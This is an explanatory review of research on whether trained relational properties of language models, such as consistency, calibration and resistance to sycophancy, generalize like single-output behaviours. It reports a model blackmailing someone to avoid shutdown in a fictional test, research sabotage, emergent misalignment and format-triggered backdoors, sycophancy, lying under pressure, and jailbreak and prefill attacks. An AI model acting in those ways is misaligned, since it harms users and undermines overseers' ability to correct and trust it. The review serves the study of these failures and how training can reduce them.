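# Do Trained Properties of Sets of Outputs Generalize Like Single-Output Behaviours?

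## What is a property of a set of outputs?

A language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text (the response). It builds the response piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can get different responses. Developers train models to respond in some ways and not in others, and much of what they want is visible in one response. A single-output behaviour is one that a reader can identify from a single response, such as refusing a request, writing in French or using bullet points.

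Developers also want relational properties, which hold or fail only for a set of responses taken together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many persistent faults of language models are failures of relational properties. A preprint of the same paper, *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (2026), opens with an example about the food additive MSG. When one user suggests that MSG is harmful, the model agrees that nobody should eat too much of it. When another user suggests that MSG is safe, the model agrees that it is totally safe. A grader who saw only one of these replies might well pass it, but the two together show that the model's answer depends on what the user suggests.

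Consistency, calibration, honesty across contexts and resistance to sycophancy are all relational in this way. Whether training instils them as broadly as it instils a refusal or a writing style is an empirical question. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and few experiments compare the two kinds of training directly.

### One run and many runs

The same distinction exists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines both kinds of property in terms of traces, where a trace is a record of one run of a program. A trace property is a condition on each run separately, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file", so a single offending run refutes it. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted traces,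 and a hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces.

Average response time illustrates the difference. Suppose a service contract requires a mean response time of no more than one second over all runs. A run with a ten-second delay does not by itself break the contract because, as *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* points out, the provider can always reply that it was an outlier. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast all the others were.

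Some hyperproperties have small counterexamples. For example, two runs can refute the rule that runs which look alike at the start must look alike throughout, though no single run can. No finite collection of runs strictly refutes a limit on the mean time, because enough additional fast runs could bring the mean back within it. Similarly, among the properties discussed below, one pair of contradictory answers is enough to show inconsistency, while a claim about calibration needs a large sample and a statistical estimate. The analogy is loose, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, and developers usually want a behaviour to be rare, whereas a proof would have to show that it never happens.

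Clarkson and Schneider also observe that deleting runs from a system never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. There is a version of this for language models. Take a model that states 70% confidence on 100 answers and gets 70 of them right. Now train it to decline half of the questions it would have got wrong. It gives 85 answers, 70 of them right, which is 82%, and it still states 70%. Every remaining answer is as good as before, accuracy is up, and the calibration is gone. (A rule against contradictions would survive the same treatment, since removing answers cannot create a clash.)

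Software testers use a similar idea in metamorphic testing, where they run a program on related inputs and check that the outputs are related as expected. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research on language tasks.

### Same answer or matching answer

Two forms of relation recur throughout this literature. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to prompt *x*, and *g* for some change to the prompt. Invariance is the requirement that the change leave the answer alone:

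*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Equivariance is the requirement that the answer change in a matching way, *g′*:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g′*(*f*(*x*))

A model that answers "yes" to "Is 17 a prime number?" should still answer "yes" when the question is reworded, and should answer "no" to "Is 17 a composite number?" A model that answers "yes" to everything is invariant to rewording but gets the composite question wrong. Pres and colleagues give a more demanding case, in which a model learns the new fact that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. It should then rate as false the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, even though it wasn't trained on that statement.

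### Four properties and the set each one needs

| Property | The set | What must hold | Answer key needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answers to paraphrases or logically linked questions | The answers match, or fit together as the questions do | No |
| Calibration | Many answers at one stated confidence | The share that is right equals the confidence | Yes |
| Non-sycophancy | Answers to one question under different user opinions | The opinion alone does not move the answer | No |
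| Honesty across contexts | A statement, and the belief the model shows elsewhere | The statement matches the belief | No |

Researchers have no agreed definition of **consistency**. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) surveys work from 2019 onwards and finds definitions that sometimes contradict each other. Several of the common ones come from logic. Semantic consistency means giving the same answer to two wordings of one question, and negational consistency means giving opposite answers to a statement and its denial. Symmetric consistency means that swapping two inputs doesn't change the answer, for example when a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Transitive consistency means that a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z also accepts that X implies Z.

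Most studies score pairs of answers and average the scores, which can hide how rarely the whole set agrees. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question with probability 0.95 on each of 20 paraphrases, independently. Any two paraphrases both get the usual answer about 90% of the time, but all 20 get it only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To raise that 36% to 95%, the model would need to give its usual answer 99.7% of the time on each paraphrase. Real lapses may not be independent. With the original 0.95 probability, the 36% would rise to 95% if all the lapses coincided and fall to zero if no two ever did.

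High accuracy guarantees some consistency, because two true answers cannot contradict each other. If each of two linked answers is wrong at most 5% of the time, they contradict each other at most 10% of the time, however the errors are related. This guarantee weakens as the set grows, and for 20 answers the limit is 100% (20 × 5%), which rules nothing out. A model can also be perfectly consistent and always wrong, for example if it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome under every phrasing of the question.

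A model is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the fraction of its answers that are right matches that confidence. For example, three in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be wrong, so one wrong answer at that level doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls calibration a "population-level property". Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to its own words, a percentage it writes out, or the amount of hedging in its prose. A model may be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

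The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, if a model states 90% confidence on 100 answers and gets 80 right, and states 60% on another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are ten percentage points and zero, so the ECE is 0.05. A lower ECE indicates better calibration, but the value depends on where the analyst draws the bins.

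Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE does not measure it, so researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, it is about 0.62, counting ties as half a win.

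If the model now states 70% on all 200 answers, 140 of which are right, its ECE drops to zero, a perfect score. But its AUROC drops to 0.5, so its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both measures for this reason. If a result about "trained calibration" gives only the ECE, readers can't tell whether the model learned anything about individual questions.

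**Non-sycophancy.** Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, without good reason. A popular older definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers only answers that align with the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. Applying that definition requires knowing the correct answers. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) avoids this requirement with a causal definition, under which a model is sycophantic if, given the same content, it would have answered differently had the user taken the other side.

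Bhalla and Gligorić's test shows why this calls for pairs of replies. They took 500 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added matched nudges to each post, towards one verdict and away from it. The score is the base-10 logarithm of how often the model gave that verdict when nudged towards it, divided by how often it did when nudged away. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, a ratio of roughly 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3. No verdict on such a post is plainly false, so no single reply could have revealed the shift. The nudges also carried no new evidence. If they had, Bhalla and Gligorić would count a change of answer as rational.

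When the correct answer is known, a grader can mark a reply wrong without seeing a second reply, but the second helps explain the error. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use the case of a model that agrees with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. The model may be deferring to the user, or it may be unable to subtract. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore analyse only items that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which lets them attribute the error to the user's claim. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses three conditions: no user belief, a wrong belief and a correct one.

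This makes the results of anti-sycophancy training harder to interpret than they seem. If a model agrees with false claims less often after such training, it may have learned the relation (ignore the opinion), or it may only have become better at stating the facts in question, which is closer to a single-output behaviour. "Sycophancy" also covers gushing praise, which anyone can recognise in a single reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues could increase or decrease a model's praise by adding a vector to its internal activations, with little effect on sycophantic agreement. Training that removes the praise may well leave the agreement in place.

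**Honesty across contexts.** Here the set contains a statement and a belief, and the belief has to be established first. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by questioning the model. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model an incentive to state a falsehood about the fact. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two indirect questions added if the question is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. If they disagree, the model has "no belief" on that item and cannot lie about it, so honesty in this sense presupposes some consistency.

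A false statement that the model also makes when asked neutrally counts as a mistake rather than dishonesty, so a model's honesty can differ from its accuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the benchmark was measuring something other than knowledge.

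### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust the model by several methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with worked responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a checker or a second model gives each one a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded responses more likely. Preference optimization starts from two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. DPO uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and doesn't need a separate reward model.

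Researchers with modest budgets often combine these methods with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product they add to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

Pres and colleagues point out that the standard SFT and RL objectives add up a separate score for each prompt, so no term links the responses to different prompts. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, but it compares them on which is better, not on whether they are consistent with each other. A relational property can still emerge from such training if the data cover enough cases, as the arithmetic on accuracy and clashes suggests. Training on the relation directly requires a consistency function, which gives a group of prompts and responses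 a high score when the responses stand in the required relation.

### How far a trained property can travel

"It generalizes" can mean different things, so it helps to separate three distances between the training data and the test. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its answer when a user adds "I think the answer is B". That sentence is a cue, which is text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. We call the request without the cue the clean prompt and the request with the cue the cued prompt.

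The test closest to training uses held-out questions with the same cue. The next closest uses held-out cue types, since a model could learn to discount "I think" and still defer to a professor. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) provides a useful range of cues. It attributes the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or an authoritative reference, and in another version it challenges the model's first answer with a follow-up that begins "Are you sure?". The test farthest from training uses held-out relations, which are different requirements, such as giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

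Single-output behaviours have a similar ladder of tests. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests about weapons can test it on new weapons requests, then on requests about fraud, and then look for changes in behaviours other than refusing. A comparison between the two kinds of property is fair only if the tests are equally far from what was trained. If a relation fails on a new cue type, and refusals were tested only on new questions, the results don't show that the relation generalizes worse.

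Pres and colleagues conjecture that training on some consistency relations may generalize to relations the model never saw. They base this on an analogy with instruction tuning, where models trained on a limited set of instruction formats learned to follow instructions in general.

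## How do ordinary single-output behaviours generalize after training?

Pres and colleagues base their conjecture on the precedent of instruction tuning, which generalized about as far as developers hoped, but that is not the usual outcome. Some trained behaviours stay close to their examples, some spread to subjects the examples didn't cover, and some appear only when the prompt resembles the training data. Any claim that relational properties generalize better or worse than ordinary behaviours has to account for this variation.

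### Training that stays close to its examples

Training generalized narrowly in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the model handles a company's email, learns that someone is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that this person is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to reveal the affair, as did other companies' models. Blackmail is a single-output behaviour because one transcript is enough to recognise it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to a gap in training coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training took place in chat, and the good conduct it produced there did not carry over to the test, where the model could act by calling tools (software functions, such as one that sends an email).

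To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated a large set of scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. This is a surprisingly small effect, given that every training example showed the right action in nearly the same situation as the tests.

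They then sampled new responses with an added instruction, for example to work openly and within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses the assistant still declined to misbehave, but it spent more of the response on the ethics of the choice. Training on responses sampled with the best instruction reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%. However, training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

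A quite different dataset did better. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice matched the result of about 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. When producing the advice, Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. In a control without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the starting 22%. The advice format alone therefore helped very little, so the dataset's distance from the test is unlikely to explain the improvement. Most of the gain came from the content of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action. The results fit that explanation, though the rewriting may have improved the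 answers in other ways too.

Small changes to the training prompts also helped the behaviour generalize further. When the researchers added tool definitions and more varied background instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the blackmail-type tests, even though the tools were no use for any of the tasks.

The evidence on how well training on documents generalizes is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written to target the test. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a separate run the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents portraying misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect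 mostly disappeared after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones. The two studies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, but together they show that training on documents does not always generalize well.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

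Some training gains do generalize, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, one at a time. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with many turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods were the best found in a search, and Anthropic did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The ten failures include deception and sycophancy, so the study mixes single-output behaviours with relational properties and cannot serve as a clean baseline for either.

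### Training that spreads

The best-known case of excessive transfer is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security holes, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data.

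In the original study, Betley and colleagues ran a control that helps explain why, using the same insecure code but having users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The training responses were the same, so the difference must come from what a response implies about its writer. A security hole suggests malice if the model inserts it secretly, but not if a teacher asked for it. Many researchers therefore think that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays, and that the bad advice and Nazi sympathies come with the new character. Soligo and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in a model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default.

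In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After training, the model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked for the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the open questions were misaligned.

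This result is relevant to relational properties because the model learned a feature of the whole set of answers, even though standard fine-tuning has no term that links one response to another. A taste for Wagner doesn't identify anyone on its own, but 90 such answers together fit one man. A model can therefore learn a pattern across its outputs without a linking term, although the developer then has little control over which pattern it learns.

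Traits can also spread through data that developers have filtered to remove them. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses written by another model, the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning and other models lacked, including blackmail in the scenario described above and confusion about the current date. Filtering out the examples that display a trait often works surprisingly poorly. For some small groups of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both the blackmail and the date confusion, but deleting the same prompts did not. The remaining data was evidently enough to pass on the traits, and Engels and Nanda do not yet know which of its features are responsible.

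### Inoculation prompting

If the request affects what a model learns from a response, as the teaching control suggests, a developer who can't fix bad responses can change the requests instead. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They instruct the model in each training prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour, fine-tune it on the original responses, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

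Wichers and colleagues studied sycophancy by training Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposes a correct solution. For example, the user says that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and the response praises the user, agrees, and works through the problem. The data fit the rule "check the answer, and agree if it is right" and the rule "agree" equally well. The model picked up a good deal of the second rule and also endorsed wrong solutions. When the researchers added the line "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts, the trained model agreed with wrong solutions less often, both on divisor problems and on other tasks. Most of the successful instructions they tried slightly reduced accuracy on the divisor problems.

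The way fine-tuning works plausibly explains this. Each update makes the training response more likely, and the update is larger when the response was unlikely. If we treat agreement as a yes-or-no choice with probability *p*, the update to the log-odds of agreeing is proportional to 1 − *p*. If the model would agree 20% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the instruction reduces 1 − *p* from 0.8 to 0.05, making the update a sixteenth as large. Because the instruction already makes the model likely to agree, training changes the weights less.

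The results partly support this. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared that with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases, and in the fifth none of the instructions produced the behaviour. But how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour does not explain why changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the arithmetic instruction much less effective, or why three instructions that produced a lot of sycophancy were poor inoculations against it.

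Instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but mostly left its sycophantic agreement unchanged or made it worse. This is consistent with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and agreement are separate inside models. Sycophancy was also measured here as the share of wrong maths solutions the model endorsed, which a grader can judge from individual replies. The experiment therefore gives more evidence about a single-output behaviour, endorsing wrong solutions, than about whether the user's opinion changes the model's answer.

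### Behaviour that returns in the right context

An inoculated model may not have learned the unwanted behaviour, or it may have learned to show it only on request. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for inoculation prompting and for two more common remedies, mixing the bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards. They asked each model the same kind of open questions in ordinary prompts and in prompts that shared a feature with the training data, such as a request to write the answer as a Python string. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only with the second kind of prompt.

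| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
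| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | up to 8.7% on a single question |

The second row shows that the ordinary test can miss misalignment. Making a tenth of the data ordinary chat brought misaligned answers under 0.4% on that test, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for a Python string. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data only lowered that rate to 22.3%.

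The other rows are less alarming. Training on ordinary chat afterwards removed nearly all of the behaviour, leaving a rate of 0.41%, or about one answer in 250. The teaching version of the data clearly affected GPT-4.1 but hardly affected GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%. In the recipe experiment, the 8.7% rate came from a question that opened with "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", and the same question about a road trip produced no misaligned answers.

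To test inoculation, Dubiński and colleagues reused the Hitler data and trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction at test time, seven of ten models gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of replies. The rate rose to nearly 100% when the instruction was included, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. However, results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona under all prompts except close copies of that instruction. It is hard to predict from these results which prompts will trigger a hidden behaviour.

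The source of the training responses also matters. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to prompts with the exact inoculation instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's responses and 11.6% after training on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation reduces emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's production training, but they evaluated their models without the training instruction. They also found that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on agentic tests. Anthropic saw the same gap between chat and action in Claude 4.

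Good behaviour can also be conditional. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the effect of its safety training apparently depended on the name.

A reader can recognise each of these misaligned answers on its own, but can detect their dependence on context only by comparing answers to the same question with and without the added text. Conditional misalignment is in that sense a failure of invariance, so researchers have tried to reduce it with consistency training.

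### What would count as transferring differently

Given this record, a relational property's failure on a new cue type is not in itself unusual. A model that ignores "I think the answer is B" but still defers to a professor has failed in much the same way as one that behaves well in chat but blackmails someone by email. To show that relational properties generalize less well, an experimenter would have to train a relational property and a single-output behaviour on similar amounts of data, test both at the same distance from training, and find that the relational property degrades more.

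Scores in such an experiment need careful interpretation because a relation involves several responses at once. Suppose that moving to a new kind of prompt lowers the chance of a good response from 99% to 95%. The score for a single-output behaviour falls by four percentage points. If failures are independent, the score for a relation that requires two good responses falls from 98% to 90%, and the score for one that requires twenty falls from 82% to 36%. The model is equally reliable on each response in all three cases, so the larger drops are not evidence that relations generalize differently. A fair comparison would test whether the relation's score falls further than the individual responses predict.

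Showing that relations between outputs generalize more broadly than single-output behaviours would be harder, since single-output behaviours have already generalized from insecure code to medical advice. One convincing result would be a model that is trained to disregard users' opinions and, without further training, more reliably gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The experimenter would also have to check that higher accuracy alone did not explain the gain.

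Relational properties might also fail in a way that no single output reveals. When developers overtrain refusal, the model refuses harmless requests, and anyone who reads one of those refusals can see the mistake. But a reader could check every reply from the uninformative model that states 70% confidence on every question, one at a time, without finding one where 70% is wrong.

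## How is a relation between outputs turned into a training signal?

Training a relational property has to include a comparison between responses. Developers can put the comparison in the reward, so that the score for one response depends on other responses, or in the data, by using the model's answer to one prompt as the target for another. Most current methods put it in the data, and the choice between the two may affect how far the training generalizes.

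### Scoring a group of responses

Pres and colleagues usually build their consistency function, written φ, from a rule of the form "if the prompts stand in relation *R*, the responses must stand in relation *S*". φ is −1 if the responses break the rule and 0 if they follow it. It is also 0 whenever the prompts don't stand in relation *R*, whatever the responses are.

For sycophancy, *R* holds between two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and *S* holds between two responses with the same meaning. For factual consistency, both relations are "contradicts", so two statements that contradict each other must get contradictory verdicts. The rule can also require responses to differ. If two users have declared conflicting values, it may require each response to fit its own user's values and not the other's. Depending on the relation, a developer can check *S*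 by comparing strings, running a program or asking another language model.

A model's responses vary from sample to sample, so training maximizes the expected score, which under this rule is minus the probability of a violation. Suppose a model calls MSG safe 80% of the time when the user suggests it is safe, and 30% of the time when the user suggests it is harmful. Two replies, one sampled under each suggestion, then disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the expected score is −0.62.

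A model that ignores the user's opinion can still score above zero. If it calls MSG safe 70% of the time whatever the user suggests, two replies disagree 42% of the time. Only a model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, so the function, applied literally, penalizes uncertainty as well as sycophancy. Most of the algorithms described below set a weaker requirement, which is that the probability of each answer stays the same whatever the user suggests.

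### Three ways to use the score

An ordinary training objective is a function *L*(θ) of the model's weights θ. A developer can add the consistency score to this objective in three ways.

A **hard constraint** forbids violations altogether. Pres and colleagues write it as maximizing *L*(θ) subject to the expected score being exactly 0. Ordinary gradient-based training can't enforce such a rule, so they suggest enforcing it when the model is in use, for example by sampling several answers and discarding those that clash. This doesn't change the weights, so the model learns nothing that could generalize.

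The developer can add the relation as a **penalty**, maximizing *L*(θ) + λ𝔼[φ], where 𝔼[φ] is the expected score and λ sets the weight on consistency. Reinforcement learning can do this with φ as the reward. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains on the expected score, comparing the rules a model states about itself with what it does. In one example, the model complies with a request although its stated rule does not predict compliance. Training can resolve the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule. Both outcomes score equally well, so a developer who prefers one has to specify that separately.

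**Posterior regularization.** The developer considers every distribution of responses that would satisfy the constraint, finds the one closest to the model's current behaviour, and trains the model towards it. Closeness means a low KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. If *Q* is the set of consistent distributions and *p* is the model, the objective is

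*L*(θ) − min KL(*q* ‖ *p*), with *q* chosen from *Q*.

The published formula has a plus sign before the KL term, but it should be a minus according to the accompanying description. In practice, researchers mostly run a single round, in which they sample responses, keep the consistent groups, and fine-tune the model on them.

### The argument for training on relations

Pres and colleagues blame sycophancy, patchy logic and overconfidence all on the assumption that developers can specify and evaluate behaviour one prompt at a time. Wider data coverage could help, but developers have already used most of the public text they can easily get, and the failures persist. Pres and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should train directly on relations between outputs.

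This shows that ordinary training does not guarantee consistency, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes inconsistency. In the MSG example, a grader who checked each reply against the evidence would have marked down at least one of them, so the inconsistency is partly due to what the grader rewarded. The argument is stronger for questions with no answer key, such as the Reddit verdicts.

The conjecture about transfer to untrained relations appears in the paper's closing discussion, without an experiment. Instruction tuning worked with a wide variety of tasks, so by analogy a fair test would train a model on many kinds of relation and test it on others. The algorithms below usually train one relation at a time, nearly always invariance to something added to the prompt, so their results bear on a much narrower version of the conjecture.

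### Copying the clean answer: BCT

These algorithms are forms of consistency training, which trains a model to behave similarly on related prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines the objective these algorithms share as an expected distance between what the model does on two versions of a prompt. They differ in how they alter the prompt, what they compare and how they measure distance.

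The simplest is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and record its step-by-step reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B.
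3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response when it sees the cued prompt.

If *y* is the recorded response, the loss is

−log *p*(*y* | cued prompt).

Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so with four options the cue is right about a quarter of the time. If the cue were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the user's opinion would still affect its answer. The researchers also used 64 paraphrases of the cue and varied its position in the prompt. To preserve the model's general abilities, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions, which the model also answered itself. As a control, they trained the same model on clean prompts with its own clean answers, because more fine-tuning on its own answers might change how it responds to cues even if the data contained no cues.

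BCT needs no answer key, so when the clean answer is wrong, it trains the model to repeat the mistake. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, dealt with this by filtering their jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. They kept only requests that the model refused when stated directly but answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They also tried a DPO version, with the model's clean response as preferred and its response to the altered prompt as rejected.

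The recorded response is also the same whether the cue is right or wrong. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests two alternatives. One shifts the model's clean answer probabilities towards the suggested option before sampling a target, as if the cue had a fixed chance of being right. The other uses the correct answer to repair or discard targets. Neither taught the models to follow right cues while resisting wrong ones.

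### Matching what happens inside the model: ACT, AttCT and MLPCT

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer reads and adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which is one kind of activation. Irpan and colleagues asked whether a model would resist a cue if its activations matched those it has on the same prompt without the cue.

Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a clean question and saved its activations, then ran it on the cued version and overwrote the prompt's activations with the saved ones. When they patched every layer, the model avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Patching a single layer in the middle of the model achieved 65%. They suggest that the remaining 14% arises partly because patching stops once the model starts writing its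 response, so it can still attend to the cue, and partly because the model makes ordinary factual errors.

Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build the patched state into the weights. Its loss is the squared distance

‖*h*(cued prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²

averaged over layers and token positions. Here *h* is the residual stream of the model in training and *h*₀ that of a frozen copy from before training. Matching at every position made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the longest stretch of text that ends both prompts. ACT brought Gemma 2 2B to 64%, about 40% of the gain from full patching. The restriction to shared endings may account for some of the shortfall.

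ACT and BCT change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its sycophancy fell, but its activations on the prompts with and without a cue moved further apart. Training with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model can therefore give the same answer to both prompts while processing them quite differently.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two variants. One is attention consistency training (AttCT), which acts on attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For every token, each attention head assigns weights to the text so far, and the weights add up to 1. AttCT trains the model to produce similar weights on the clean and cued prompts, measuring the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence.

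The other variant, MLPCT, compares activations in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has gathered information. It minimizes one minus the cosine similarity between these activations on the two prompts, which depends on their direction but not their size. Gautam and colleagues freeze the MLP's weights and train adapters on the attention weights, so the model has to change what information reaches the MLP.

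ACT, AttCT and MLPCT appear to work through a shared pathway in the residual stream despite their different losses, while BCT learns a distinct direction. The three also need some text that both prompts contain and that the cue affects. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT worked for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", but the three internal losses gave almost no training signal. The signal was probably weak because the two prompts are identical up to the inserted words. Activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations on the shared text already match.

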